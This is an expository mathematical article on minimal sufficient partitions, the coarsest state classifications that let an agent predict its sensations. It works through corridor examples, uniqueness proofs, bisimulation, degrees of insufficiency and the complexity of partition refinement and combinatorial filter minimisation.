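# Minimal sufficient partitions: which distinctions an agent must draw to predict its sensations

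## The question and the concepts it needs

A minimal sufficient partition is the coarsest sorting of a world's states into classes that meets two conditions. States that produce different sensations must be in different classes, and the current class and the agent's next action must together determine the next class. An agent that tracked only these classes could predict what it would sense after any sequence of actions. The idea belongs to automata theory, robotics and the mathematics of cognition, and it also provides a standard for judging the internal states of trained neural networks.

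Any agent with limited sensors faces the question of when it must distinguish between two situations that look alike now. Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle (2022), in *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition*, borrow an illustration from a Soviet comedy film of the 1970s, in which a man from Moscow ends up in a Leningrad apartment identical to his own. Even his key fits, and for a while he believes he is at home. He can ignore the difference between the two cities and still predict correctly as long as everything he does there turns out as it would have in Moscow. The difference begins to matter once some action open to him, such as walking to his office, would turn out differently.

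Informally, an agent must distinguish two situations that look alike if some course of action would later make them look different. That course of action may be long, because the situations can look alike for many steps before a difference appears. The agent must draw the distinction even if it never takes that course of action, as long as it could. For example, an agent that never walks to the office still needs to know which city it is in to predict what would happen if it walked there.

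### A corridor and two bodies

A small example from the same paper introduces the vocabulary. Its world is a corridor of five cells, numbered −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The two end cells smell bad. The agent's only sensor reports "smell" there and "no smell" in the three cells between them. The agent cannot sense its cell number directly.

Two bodies can live in this corridor. They carry the same sensor but have different actions:

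- the left–right body can move one cell to the left or one cell to the right, and has no heading;
- the turning body can turn around on the spot, or step forward one cell in the direction it faces.

If either body tries to move through the wall at the end of the corridor, it stays where it is.

A *world state* is a complete description of the agent's body and its environment at one moment. For the left–right body, the cell number is a complete description, so there are five world states. For the turning body, the world state must also include the heading, because a step forward from cell 1 leads to cell 2 if the body faces right and to cell 0 if it faces left. The world state is then a pair (x, b), where x is the cell and b is 1 for facing right and −1 for facing left. This gives ten world states in the same corridor.

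An *action* takes the agent from one world state to another. In the corridor these transitions are *deterministic*, meaning that a given action in a given world state always leads to the same next world state. The table lists all the transitions.

| Body | World state | Action | Next world state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left–right | x | left | max(x − 1, −2) |
| Left–right | x | right | min(x + 1, 2) |
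| Turning | (x, b) | turn | (x, −b) |
| Turning | (x, b) | forward | (min(max(x + b, −2), 2), b) |

The "max" and "min" represent the walls. Weinstein and colleagues call any set of states with such a rule an automaton. Computer scientists usually reserve that word for a finite machine with a starting state and a set of accepting states. Their broader definition includes no starting or accepting states and allows infinitely many states, but it excludes worlds in which an action can have several outcomes or none.

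A *sensation* is the sensor's reading at a world state, and the *sensor map* is the function that assigns a sensation to each world state. In this example, the map assigns "smell" when x is −2 or 2 and "no smell" otherwise, whatever the heading. LaValle, the roboticist among the three, had already described sensors this way in the section *Sensors* of his textbook *Planning Algorithms* (2006), where he defines a sensor by the set of its possible readings and a mapping that produces them. He also warns there that whoever models the sensor assumes the state is known, although the robot carrying the sensor does not know it.

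The left–right body's sensor reads "no smell" in both cell 0 and cell 1. After one move to the right, an agent that started in cell 1 smells the end of the corridor and an agent that started in cell 0 does not, so the agent has to tell these two cells apart to predict what it will smell. The sensor also gives the same reading at the two ends, cells −2 and 2, and the same action distinguishes them. Moving right from cell −2 takes the agent out of the smell, while at cell 2 the agent runs into the wall and the smell continues.

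Some differences between world states never affect what the agent senses. Suppose the floor of cell 0 could be blue or green. A complete description of the world now includes the colour, so the left–right body has ten world states instead of five. But the colour never affects what the agent smells, whatever moves it makes, so an agent that ignores the colour predicts its sensations exactly as well as one that records it.

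### Partitions, coarser and finer

A *partition* divides a set into non-overlapping *classes* that together cover the whole set. It does not distinguish between items in the same class. Every sensor map produces a partition by grouping world states that give the same sensation. For the left–right body, the sensor's partition has two classes, {−2, 2} and {−1, 0, 1}. The names of the classes are irrelevant. An agent whose sensor printed "A" and "B" instead of "smell" and "no smell" would draw the same distinctions.

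One partition is a *refinement* of another if it draws every distinction the other draws, and possibly more. The partition {−2}, {2}, {−1, 0, 1} refines the sensor's partition because it keeps the ends apart from the middle and also separates the two ends. If one partition refines a different one, the first is *finer* and the second is *coarser*. The finest partition of the corridor puts each cell in its own class, and the coarsest puts all five cells together. Some pairs of partitions are not comparable, meaning that neither refines the other. For example, the partition {−2, −1}, {0, 1, 2} separates the two ends, which the sensor's partition does not, but it groups cell −2 with cell −1, which the sensor's partition keeps apart.

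The word "minimal" needs some care, because the literatures order partitions in opposite directions. Mathematicians often write a partition as an equivalence relation, which is the set of all pairs of items that it does *not* distinguish. Counting ordered pairs, and counting each cell as paired with itself, the corridor gives these figures:

| Partition of the five cells | Classes | Pairs not distinguished |
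|---|---|---|
| Each cell on its own | 5 | 5 |
| The sensor's partition | 2 | 13 |
| All cells together | 1 | 25 |

In the phrase "minimal sufficient partition", "minimal" means drawing the fewest distinctions, so the minimal partition is the coarsest one that still meets the requirements. This needs stating because the finest partition is the largest when partitions are ordered by their number of classes, but the smallest when they are compared as sets of pairs of elements in the same class. Weinstein and colleagues use both orders within one paper.

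The present class and the action must determine the next class, and the partition must also separate states with different sensations, or in other words refine the sensor's partition. Without the second requirement, one could put all states in a single class, since the next class would always be the same as the present one. *Constructing a derived information transition equation*, another section of LaValle's textbook, notes that a summary with only one possible value is trivially sufficient. Such a summary can't be used to predict smells.

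At the opposite extreme, the partition that puts each world state in its own class meets both requirements in any deterministic world, but it may keep distinctions that no action could reveal, such as the colour of the floor. Weinstein and colleagues proved that such a world has exactly one coarsest partition that meets both requirements. They used the corridor to show that this coarsest partition can depend on the agent's body as well as on the place.

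### World states and histories

An outside observer, who sees the cell number and knows the table of transitions, can sort world states. The agent has only its *history*, the sequence of its actions and sensations so far. LaValle's chapter *Sensors and Information Spaces* also includes the initial conditions in the history, meaning what the agent can assume about where it started.

One can also partition histories, but they are a different kind of thing from world states and do not match them one to one. Suppose the left–right body may have started in any of the five cells.

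| History so far | Cells where the agent may now be |
|---|---|
| no smell | −1, 0 or 1 |
| no smell, right, no smell | 0 or 1 |
| no smell, right, smell | 2 |
| smell, right, smell | 2 |

A single history can be consistent with several world states, and different histories can end in the same world state. The corridor has five cells, but the number of possible histories is unlimited because every action makes the history longer.

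A partition of world states therefore shows which differences in the world affect future sensations, but the agent may not be able to tell which class it is in. If the left–right agent's whole history is "no smell", it cannot know whether it is in cell 0 or cell 1, even though a correct prediction depends on which. A partition of histories shows which differences in its own past the agent must remember and which it can forget. In a noisy world, two histories belong to the same class if they give the same probabilities for all future sensations under every course of action. These classes are called causal states.

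Weinstein and colleagues make a similar distinction when they discuss how to compute a partition. The computation can start with the full table of transitions, which they call the global perspective, or use only the actions taken and the sensations that followed, which they call the agent's perspective. They add that "the agent's perspective" describes a limit on information and does not imply that the agent itself does the computing.

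### Where the question comes from

Engineers met the question in the 1950s, when they designed relay circuits with memory. Huffman (1954), in *The Synthesis of Sequential Switching Circuits*, described the behaviour required of a circuit in a "flow table", which lists the circuit's stable conditions and what follows from each when the input changes. A designer might list more conditions than the circuit needs, and each extra one could require more relays. Under Huffman's test, two conditions can be merged if every possible sequence of inputs gives the same outputs from both. In one of his tables, conditions 3 and 8 can be merged because they have the same input and output, and every change of input leads to the same result from both. Conditions 4 and 7 also share an input and an output, but they must stay separate because one change of input leads from 4 to condition 6 and from 7 to condition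 3, and the outputs of 6 and 3 differ. The same argument separated cells 0 and 1, with actions in place of inputs and sensations in place of outputs. Edward Moore worked on the same problem, and George Mealy's *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits* (1955) built on both men's work. State minimisation then became a standard topic of automata theory. The survey *Minimization of Automata* (2010) compares Moore's method, which refines a partition step by step, with a later and more complicated one by John Hopcroft.

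In robotics, the question became how much a machine needs to sense and remember. On his research page, *Robot Brains and Information Spaces*, LaValle asks this about chores such as cleaning a floor. At one extreme, a designer wires a contact sensor straight to the motors; at the other, the robot maintains a perfect map and always knows its position on it. LaValle approached the problem through information spaces, an idea he traces to 1940s game theory, which dealt with players who cannot see the full state of the game. In *Planning Algorithms*, an information space is the set of all possible histories, or a simpler set made by summarising them. A robot may discard its history and keep only the summary if the present summary, the action and the new observation always determine the next summary. LaValle calls such a summary "sufficient", by analogy with the sufficient statistics of decision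 theory. The book's notes under *Further Reading* list related concepts from other researchers, such as knowledge states and perceptual equivalence classes. In 2022, Weinstein and colleagues restated LaValle's condition for partitions of any set of states with transitions, including states of the world. For a deterministic world, the condition leaves out the new observation, so the present class and the action must determine the next class. They did this partly for philosophical reasons, because they wanted a mathematics for enactivism, the position that cognition consists in an organism's interactions with its environment and that basic minds work without internal representations. Sufficiency suited this aim because it relates present sensations to later ones and does not require comparing a model in the agent's head with the world outside.

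## The coarsest partition of world states that predicts sensations

In a deterministic world, a partition supports prediction if the present class and the action always determine the next class. To state this as a formula, write τ(x, u) for the world state that follows when the agent takes action u in world state x, and let g(x) be the name of the class that contains x. The partition is *sufficient* if, for all world states x and y and every action u,

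if g(x) = g(y), then g(τ(x, u)) = g(τ(y, u)).

In other words, no action takes two states from one class into two different classes.

The same test applies to the sensor's partition, with the sensor map h in place of g. The left–right body's sensor fails the test because cells 0 and 1 give the same reading, but moving right from them leads to different readings. A sensor that gave the cell number would pass, and an agent with that sensor could predict each reading from the previous one without remembering anything else.

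If the sensor's partition is not sufficient, the agent needs a *sufficient refinement* of it, which is a sufficient partition that also separates states with different sensations. The agent can then predict its sensations any number of steps ahead from the present class and its sequence of actions, because each class and action determine the next class, and all the states in a class give the same sensation. Sakcak, Weinstein and LaValle (2022), in *The Limits of Learning and Planning*, use this argument for a robot whose sensor map is itself sufficient. Once the robot's rule for choosing actions is fixed, its first observation determines all the later ones.

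Weinstein and colleagues call a sufficient refinement *minimal* if no strictly coarser partition is also a sufficient refinement. This definition does not guarantee that a world has only one minimal sufficient refinement, so uniqueness needs a proof.

### The quotient and bisimulation

The *quotient* is the smaller system that results from treating each class as a single state. It has an arrow labelled u from class A to class B whenever action u leads from at least one state in A to a state in B.

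For the left–right body, the quotient by the sensor's partition has two states, "smell" and "no smell". Two arrows labelled "right" leave "no smell". One comes from cell 1 and leads to "smell", and the other comes from cells −1 and 0 and leads back to "no smell". To an agent that tracked only these two states, moving right from "no smell" would seem to produce a smell at random, although the corridor is deterministic.

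A sufficient partition removes this apparent randomness and makes the quotient deterministic, because all arrows with a given label that leave a class end in the same class. The converse also holds. If only one arrow labelled u leaves each class, then two states in the same class must go to the same class under u, which is the definition of sufficiency. Weinstein and colleagues proved this equivalence for systems in which every action is available in every state. They add that, as far as they know, earlier work mentioned only that sufficiency makes the quotient deterministic.

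*Bisimulation* is a closely related idea in computer science. A relation between states is a bisimulation if, whenever x and y are related and an action u can take x to x′, u can also take y to some y′ related to x′, and the same holds with x and y exchanged. If the states have sensations, related states must also have the same sensation. In a deterministic world, u has only one outcome from y, so y′ must be τ(y, u), and for a partition the condition reduces to sufficiency.

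Sufficiency and bisimulation differ when an action can have several outcomes. Suppose pressing a button unpredictably lights either a red or a green lamp. A sufficient partition must put all the outcomes in one class, so no partition that separates red from green is sufficient, not even the finest one. The finest partition is still a bisimulation, because bisimulation only requires related states to have matching outcomes.

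A bisimulation can also relate the states of two systems, such as a world and a robot's internal system. Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024), in *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, call a pairing of the two "surpriseless" if any two sequences of actions that bring the robot to the same internal state also lead to the same sensation. They proved that, if the combined system can reach any of its states from any other, a surpriseless pairing is the same thing as a bisimulation between world and robot. This matters because one can check for surprises using only the robot's internal states and sensations.

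### Why there is exactly one coarsest partition

The uniqueness proof combines sufficient partitions into a coarser one, called their *join*. Suppose the corridor's floor can be blue or green and its ceiling white or black, and neither colour affects the smell. Then the partition by cell and ceiling colour is sufficient, and so is the partition by cell and floor colour, but neither refines the other.

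The join puts two states in the same class if they are connected by a chain of states in which each neighbouring pair shares a class in at least one of the partitions. For example, two states might have the body in the same cell, but one has a blue floor and white ceiling and the other has a green floor and black ceiling. Neither partition merges them, but the state with a green floor and white ceiling connects them, because it differs from the first only in floor colour and from the second only in ceiling colour. The join therefore merges them, and it ignores both colours.

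The proof takes the join of *all* the sufficient refinements of the sensor's partition.

1. There is at least one sufficient refinement to join. The partition that puts each state in its own class is always one.
2. The join separates states with different sensations. Each neighbouring pair in a chain shares a class in some sufficient refinement, so the two states have the same sensation. Every state in the chain therefore has the same sensation.
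3. The join is sufficient. Suppose a chain z₁, z₂, …, zₖ connects x to y, and apply the same action u to every state in it. Each neighbouring pair shared a class in some sufficient partition, so after the action the pair still shares a class in that partition. The new states form a chain from τ(x, u) to τ(y, u), and the join merges those two states as well.
4. The join is the only minimal sufficient refinement. It merges every pair that any sufficient refinement merges, so it is at least as coarse as all of them. Any other sufficient refinement is strictly finer than the join and so is not minimal.

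This result is Theorem 4.22 in the preprint by Weinstein and colleagues and Theorem 4.19 in the journal version. It places no limit on the number of states or actions, so it also covers a robot whose position varies continuously. The proof gives no practical way to find the partition because it assumes that every sufficient refinement is already known.

Automata theorists knew the finite form of the underlying fact much earlier. *Assisted Problem Solving and Decompositions of Finite Automata* (2007) states it for partitions with the "S.P." property, the older name for sufficiency, and defines the join by the same kind of chain. Robot filters are programs that keep a running summary of sensor readings. In *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) trace the reduction of these filters partly to Hartmanis and Stearns's 1960s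 work on decomposing automata.

Equivalently, the coarsest partition merges two states exactly when every sequence of actions, including the empty one, gives the same final sensation from both. This partition is sufficient because if no sequence distinguishes x from y, then no sequence beginning with u does, so no sequence distinguishes τ(x, u) from τ(y, u). No sufficient refinement can merge more, since two states in the same class of such a refinement give the same sensations under every sequence of actions. The formal definition therefore agrees with the informal rule that an agent must distinguish two situations if some course of action would make them look different.

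### The corridor worked by hand

In a small world, one can find the partition by repeatedly splitting the sensor's classes. Two states in the same class must go in separate classes if some action takes them to different classes. The splitting stops when no class contains such a pair.

For the left–right body, one round is enough. The table shows what the body senses in each cell now and after each action.

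| Cell | Now | After left | After right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | smell | smell | no smell |
| −1 | no smell | smell | no smell |
| 0 | no smell | no smell | no smell |
| 1 | no smell | no smell | smell |
| 2 | smell | no smell | smell |

No two rows are the same, so the partition goes from two classes to five, and the agent must distinguish every cell.

Another way to see this is to suppose that the agent merges any two cells in the corridor. *The hereditariness problem for the Černý conjecture* (2025), a paper on finite automata, calls the finest sufficient partition that merges a pair of states the "congruence generated by" that pair. Repeated moves to the right take one of the two cells to cell 2, at the wall, and the other to cell 1, so cells 1 and 2 must also merge. Moves to the left then merge 0 with 1, −1 with 0, and −2 with −1, until all five cells are in one class. The left–right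 body therefore has only two sufficient partitions, the finest and the coarsest. If a sensor gives different readings in any two cells, the agent must distinguish all five.

The turning body has ten world states, each a pair (x, b) of cell and heading. The product p = b·x gives the body's position relative to the direction it faces. At an end, p is 2 if the body faces the wall and −2 if its back is to the wall.

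| p | World states | Now | After forward | After turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (−2, 1) and (2, −1) | smell | no smell | smell |
| −1 | (−1, 1) and (1, −1) | no smell | no smell | no smell |
| 0 | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | no smell | no smell | no smell |
| 1 | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | no smell | smell | no smell |
| 2 | (2, 1) and (−2, −1) | smell | smell | smell |

The rows for p = −1 and p = 0 are the same, so the first round of splitting produces four classes. A step forward takes the body from p = −1 to p = 0 and from p = 0 to p = 1. Those destinations are now in different classes, so the second round separates p = −1 from p = 0. This gives five classes of two states each.

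No further splitting is possible, because the new value of p depends only on the old value and the action. A step forward raises p by one, unless p is already 2, and a turn changes p to −p. From the class, the agent can tell how many steps it can take before it reaches the end it faces, but not which end that is.

Both bodies have five classes, but their quotients differ. The classes in each quotient can be pictured in a row from −2 to 2, with a smell at each end.

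- For the left–right body, "right" moves one place up the row and "left" moves one place down. Each action has no effect at its own end of the row.
- For the turning body, "forward" moves one place up the row and has no effect at 2. "Turn" exchanges −2 with 2 and −1 with 1, and leaves 0 where it is.

These systems are different however we rename their classes and actions. Turning twice always returns the body to the class where it started, but neither of the left–right body's actions does this from every class when taken twice.

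The sensor and the corridor are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the body. The left–right body must distinguish cell −2 from cell 2, but the turning body does not need to when it faces the wall. In cell 1, however, the turning body can be in either of two classes, depending on its heading. Weinstein and colleagues (2022) take this to mean that the two agents "enact different environments" in the same physical place.

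They also suggest an example from human vision. Many combinations of head and eye position point the gaze in the same direction. If each combination starts as a separate state, labelled by what the person sees, the minimal sufficient refinement does not distinguish combinations with the same gaze direction. In their view, this is one way a person could learn to recognise a gaze direction however the head and eyes produce it. One reason for caution is that the eye's movement has limits, as movement along the corridor does at its walls. An eye already turned as far as it can go does not respond to a further movement in the same way as an eye that still has room to turn.

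### Predicting once and continuing to predict

At the turning body's four-class stage, the present class and the action determine the next sensation but not the next class. They determine the next sensation because all the states in a class have the same row in the table. These four classes form the coarsest partition that separates different sensations and lets the class and action determine the next sensation.

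Suppose someone who can see the corridor tells the agent, before each action, which of the four classes it is in. The agent can then always predict its next sensation correctly. Now suppose the agent is told its class only once and must keep track of it from then on. If it starts in the class that contains both p = −1 and p = 0, it correctly predicts no smell after one step forward. But it can't work out its new class, so it can't predict the sensation after a second step, which is a smell if p started at 0 and no smell if p started at −1.

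An agent that updates its own class therefore needs five classes, although four are enough for predicting one step at a time with outside help. In general, the sensor's partition determines the present sensation, and each round of splitting extends the prediction by one step. When a round produces no new split, the partition determines all future sensations.

Weinstein and colleagues explain sufficiency as the condition that the current sensation and the chosen action determine the next sensation. This is accurate for a sensor map, because its classes are the sensations. For a refinement, determining only the next sensation is too weak a requirement, since the four-class partition would meet it without being sufficient.

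### Symmetries, and worlds where nothing merges

A *symmetry* of a deterministic world is a one-to-one rearrangement f of its states such that, for every action u, acting and then rearranging gives the same result as rearranging and then acting, so f(τ(x, u)) = τ(f(x), u). For the turning body, the rearrangement that sends (x, b) to (−x, −b) is a symmetry. It rotates the body by half a turn about the middle of the corridor and exchanges the two world states in each row of the second table.

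Weinstein and colleagues proved that a partition is sufficient if it groups together the states that a symmetry, applied any number of times forwards or backwards, carries into one another. If the symmetry also preserves every sensation, this partition refines the sensor's partition, so the minimal sufficient refinement is at least as coarse. For the turning body, this reduces ten states to at most five groups before any splitting by hand.

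The left–right body has no such symmetry. Exchanging cell x with cell −x preserves the smell but not the effects of the actions. Moving left from cell 1 leads to cell 0, which is its own mirror image, but moving left from cell −1, the mirror image of cell 1, leads to cell −2. The exchange would be a symmetry only if the names "left" and "right" were also swapped.

The action set matters in the same way for a body in a two-by-two grid that can step forward or turn 90 degrees counterclockwise. The four cells and four headings give 16 world states. Rotating the whole arrangement by a quarter turn is a symmetry, but reflecting it is not, because reflection changes counterclockwise turns into clockwise ones.

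States can also merge without any symmetry. Suppose states A and B produce the same sensation, and the only action leads from A to B and from B back to itself. Swapping A and B is not a symmetry, because B never leads to A. But the agent senses the same thing forever from either state, so the two states merge.

How far states can be merged depends heavily on the sensor. Weinstein and colleagues illustrate this with a world whose states are all the finite strings of 0s and 1s, and whose two actions append a 0 or a 1. If the sensor reports only whether the string's length is divisible by three, the infinitely many states merge into three classes, one for each remainder.

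The next example is a sensor that reports whether the number of 0s and the number of 1s are both prime. Both versions of the paper claim that no two strings can merge here. This is wrong as stated, because the strings 01 and 10 each contain one 0 and one 1. Adding the same symbols to both keeps their counts the same, so no sequence of actions distinguishes them. The coarsest partition groups strings with the same pair of counts.

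No coarser partition predicts the readings. Suppose that one string has m 1s and another has m + d, with d > 0. There is a prime p ≥ m for which p + d is not prime. Otherwise p, p + d, p + 2d, ... would all be prime, but p + pd is divisible by p. If we add p − m 1s to both strings, along with enough 0s to make the first string's count of 0s prime, the two strings produce different readings. The same argument works if the counts of 0s differ.

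A different sensor, which reports whether the string reads the same backwards, does give the result that the example was meant to show. For any two different strings, let s be the shorter one, or either one if their lengths are equal, and let t be the other.

- If t does not begin with s, add the reverse of s to both. The string that started as s now reads the same backwards, and the one that started as t does not.
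- If t begins with s, look at the next symbol in t, and add the opposite symbol followed by the reverse of s. Again only the string that started as s reads the same backwards.

Some sequence of actions therefore distinguishes every pair of strings, and the agent must keep every state separate.

### Where uniqueness fails

The uniqueness theorem depends on two assumptions. Every action must have exactly one outcome in every state, and the partition must predict from the present class without using earlier ones. Weinstein and colleagues give a counterexample for each.

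Their example of a missing action has five states, numbered 0 to 4, and one action. The action leads from 0 to 3 and from 2 to 4, and it is unavailable in the other states. States 0, 1 and 2 look alike, while 3 and 4 each look different from everything else. States 0 and 2 must separate, because their outcomes look different. State 1 has no outcome at all, so the definition of sufficiency allows it to share a class with either of them. This gives two coarsest sufficient refinements:

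- {0, 1}, {2}, {3}, {4}
- {0}, {1, 2}, {3}, {4}

Their join would put 0, 1 and 2 in one class, which is not sufficient. The proof breaks down at its third step, because the chain from 0 to 2 passes through state 1, and after the action there is nothing in that place to connect 3 to 4. (The paper's explanation attributes the failure to state 2, but the state without an exit is 1.)

Either of two changes restores uniqueness here. The first is to define a transition for every action in every state, for instance by letting an unavailable action leave the state unchanged, as happens at the corridor's walls. The second is to replace sufficiency with bisimulation. A state that lacks an action is not bisimilar to a state that has it, so state 1 gets its own class.

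The other counterexample concerns prediction from several past steps. A partition is *n-sufficient* if the classes at the last n moments, including the present one, together with the actions taken from them, determine the next class. Ordinary sufficiency is the case n = 1. The example again has a single action, which moves the world along two separate tracks:

- 0 → 1 → 2, and then 2 repeats;
- 3 → 4 → 5, and then 5 repeats.

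States 0, 1, 3 and 4 look alike, while 2 and 5 each have their own sensation. The sensor's partition is not 2-sufficient, because the runs 0, 1 and 3, 4 look the same, but 2 follows one and 5 follows the other. In the journal version, Weinstein and colleagues give two ways of splitting the four similar states so that the partition becomes 2-sufficient:

- {0, 1} and {3, 4}, where the class stays the same during the first two moments of each run but differs between the tracks;
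- {0, 4} and {1, 3}, where both tracks pass through the same two classes in opposite orders.

In each case, the classes at the first two moments reveal the track. Both partitions are also as coarse as possible, because the only way to coarsen either without merging states with different sensations is to undo the split.

The preprint by Weinstein and colleagues gives {0, 3} and {1, 4} in place of the split {0, 1} and {3, 4}. The partition into {0, 3} and {1, 4} fails the test because both tracks pass through the same two classes in the same order. It is the only one of the seven ways to divide four states into two groups that fails, so the example has six coarsest partitions.

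The join of the journal version's two partitions puts all four similar states back together, so joining doesn't preserve 2-sufficiency. The argument by chains fails because it has to connect whole runs, not just single states. Take the run from 0 to 1 and the run from 3 to 4. A chain between their first states, 0 and 3, can pass through 1, and a chain between their second states, 1 and 4, can pass through 3, but the world has no run from 1 to 3 to connect the two runs.

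In this world, an agent that predicts from the present class alone must distinguish all six states. If it also uses the previous class, it needs only four classes.

### The degree of insufficiency

An n-sufficient partition is also m-sufficient for every m greater than n, because an agent that looks further back can ignore the extra steps. Weinstein and colleagues use this to define the *degree of insufficiency* of a sensor map in a deterministic world as the smallest n for which the map is n-sufficient. If no such n exists, the degree is infinite.

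A sensor that always gives the same reading has degree 0, since the agent needs no information to predict it. A sufficient sensor with more than one reading has degree 1. The sensor that reports whether a string's length is divisible by three has degree 2. Its readings repeat in the order yes, no, no, so either reading can follow a single "no", but the last two readings always determine the next. The sensor on the two separate tracks has degree 3. The agent needs three readings because the state sequences 0, 1 and 3, 4 give the same two readings but lead to different ones, while every sequence of three states ends in state 2 or 5, each of which has its own reading and then repeats.

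The intuition in the paper is that an agent has more difficulty becoming attuned to an environment with a higher degree. For the left–right agent in the corridor, the degree is infinite, although the minimal sufficient partition has only five classes. The agent can start in cell −1 or cell 0 and alternate between moving right and left indefinitely. It never smells anything from either starting point, yet at every moment some action would give different results in the two cases, so no fixed number of past steps is enough to tell them apart. The degree is also infinite for the turning body, which can turn around on the spot indefinitely in cell 0 or cell 1.

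An agent with an infinite degree may still be able to predict its sensations. Once the left–right agent has smelled an end and moved to find out which end it is, it can keep track of its cell forever by updating its class with each move. But it relies on information carried forward from that discovery, which may have happened longer ago than any fixed number of steps.

Weinstein and colleagues also propose using the degree to compare agents in the same environment, this time with the agent's internal states as the classes. A lower degree would then indicate a better-attuned agent. They recognise that the comparison needs constraints, such as requiring the agent to visit certain kinds of state regularly to survive, because an agent that never interacts with its environment has nothing to predict wrongly.

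## Computing the partition, from outside and by acting

An observer who has the full table of transitions can find the minimal sufficient partition as in the corridor, by splitting the sensor's classes until no action takes two members of one class to different classes. Computer scientists call this *partition refinement*. In a deterministic world with finitely many states, the procedure must stop, because each split adds a class and there cannot be more classes than states. The resulting partition is sufficient. It is also the coarsest sufficient refinement of the sensor's classes, because the procedure separates two states only when every sufficient refinement must separate them. States with different sensations must be apart, and if two states must be apart, so must any two states that the same action takes to them.

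### Running times

Moore's method splits the classes in rounds and re-examines every state in each round. According to *Minimization of Automata*, a round takes time of order kn for n states and k actions. If the sensor has two readings, the method starts with two classes, so at most n − 2 rounds can split a class. The worst-case time is therefore of order kn².

A one-way corridor of n cells needs all n − 2 rounds. Its only action moves the body one cell to the right, except in the last cell, where the body stays put. Only the last cell smells. The first round separates the next-to-last cell from the cells before it, the second round separates the cell before that, and so on. Worlds that need this many rounds are rare. *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) proves that, for a fixed set of actions, Moore's method takes time of order n log n on average over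 random automata. In the paper's experiments, it also seemed faster on average than Hopcroft's method, which has the better worst case.

Hopcroft's method avoids re-examining states that are not about to change. It takes a class C and an action u from a waiting list, finds all the states that u takes into C, and splits every class that contains both some of those states and some other states. The main saving comes when a class that the method has already used splits in two, because only the smaller part has to go on the list. Within each remaining class, u already takes either all the states or none of them into the old class. Once the same is true of the smaller part, it must also be true of the larger part.

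Each time a state returns to the list with a given action, its class is at most half as large as before. This can happen at most log₂ n times, so the total time is of order kn log n. For a million states, that is about 20 million steps per action instead of a trillion. In the one-way corridor, every class that goes on the list contains a single cell, and the time grows only in proportion to the corridor's length.

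Robert Paige and Robert Tarjan extended the idea to worlds in which an action can have several outcomes or none. *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (Groote, Martens and de Vink, 2022) gives the worst-case time of their method as order m log n, where m is the number of transitions. An earlier method by Kanellakis and Smolka took order mn time. Both methods compute the coarsest bisimulation, which is the minimal sufficient partition if the world is deterministic.

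Groote and colleagues also proved that better bookkeeping can't make refinement much faster. They counted how many states must move to new classes during refinement, and found families of deterministic worlds in which any algorithm of this kind needs time of order (m + n) log n, even with only two actions.

With a single action, a different technique by Paige, Tarjan and Robert Bonic takes linear time. Every state then eventually leads to a cycle, and the repeating pattern of sensations around the cycle determines the classes. For example, if six states in a ring give the sensations A, N, A, A, N, A, the pattern A, N, A occurs twice, so states on opposite sides of the ring merge. The technique then works backwards along the paths that lead into the ring. Groote and colleagues showed that this shortcut does not help refinement with two or more actions, because the same lower bound holds even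 if the algorithm is given the classes in the counterparts of these cycles.

### Why undefined transitions make the problem hard

Computing the partition becomes much harder if some transitions are undefined and the observer may fill the gaps however it likes. For such worlds, Sakcak and colleagues define sufficiency so that two states in the same class need to agree only on actions available in both.

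Suppose four states a, b, c and d look alike, and there are three actions:

- action 1 is available only in a and b;
- action 2 is available only in b and c;
- action 3 is available only in c and d.

Each action leads to a red light from the first state listed and to a green light from the second. States a and b therefore cannot share a class, nor can b and c, or c and d. The two states in any other pair have no action in common, so they can share a class.

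An observer who merges a with c can also merge b with d, which leaves two classes. An observer who merges a with d is left with three, because b and c conflict with each other and each conflicts with a member of the merged class. Both partitions are minimal, since neither can be made coarser and remain sufficient, but one has fewer classes. The choice arises because the relation "can share a class" is no longer transitive. State a can share a class with d, and d can share one with b, but a cannot share one with b.

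Finding the partition with the fewest classes is the same problem as colouring a graph. Each state is a dot, and a line joins any two states that conflict. Sorting the states into classes means colouring the dots so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Any graph can arise in this way, with one action for each line. No known algorithm efficiently decides, for every graph, whether three colours are enough, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Weinstein and colleagues note that deciding whether a sufficient refinement with k classes exists is NP-complete. It is still easy to find *some* partition that cannot be made coarser. An algorithm can merge one pair at a time, along with any merges that this forces, and reject a merge that leads to a conflict.

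The problem arises in practice in robotics. A *combinatorial filter* is a finite machine whose transitions are labelled with sensor readings and whose states are labelled with outputs, such as "the robot is in the target region". A missing transition means that the reading cannot occur in that state. O'Kane and Shell proved, by a reduction from graph 3-colouring, that finding the smallest equivalent filter is NP-hard, as Rahmani and O'Kane recount in *Equivalence notions for state space minimization of combinatorial filters*. Saberifar and colleagues later showed that the problem stays hard for tree-shaped filters, and that even approximating the smallest size is NP-hard.

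Bisimulation avoids the difficulty, but the filter it produces can be much larger than necessary. One of Rahmani and O'Kane's examples is a robot that senses only the order in which four landmarks appear around it and has to know whether it is in a particular region. An obvious filter for this task has 15 states and the smallest has 3, but bisimulation merges none of the 15. Bisimulation finds, in polynomial time, the smallest filter that gives the same outputs *and* allows exactly the same sequences of readings.

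The smallest filter may not correspond to a partition. *Cover Combinatorial Filters and their Minimization Problem (Extended Version)* (2020) corrected earlier work on this point. In an example from Rahmani and O'Kane, a state v6 can merge with v5 or with v7, but v5 and v7 conflict. A partition can include only one of these merges, and the choice can prevent further merges among the states that lead to these three. A *cover* allows overlapping classes, so v6 can belong to both {v5, v6} and {v6, v7}. For every n ≥ 10, Rahmani and O'Kane constructed a filter of n states whose best partition has (n − 6)/4 more classes, rounded down, than its best cover.

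Zhang and Shell (2022), in *A general class of combinatorial filters that can be minimized efficiently*, trace the hardness to two factors: the pattern of which states are compatible, as in the example with a, b, c and d, and the fact that merging two states forces their successors to merge under every reading the two states share. The problem is easy if no transitions are missing. It is also easy if each reading appears on only one transition, because then no two states share a reading.

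For other filters, researchers use general-purpose solvers. *Accelerating combinatorial filter reduction through constraints* (2020), for instance, formulates the problem as a nonlinear integer program with a polynomial number of constraints. *A fixed-parameter tractable algorithm for combinatorial filter reduction* (2023) instead looks for features of a filter that keep the problem manageable as long as they are small. Earlier research had ruled out two candidates, the size of the output and the largest number of times any one reading appears.

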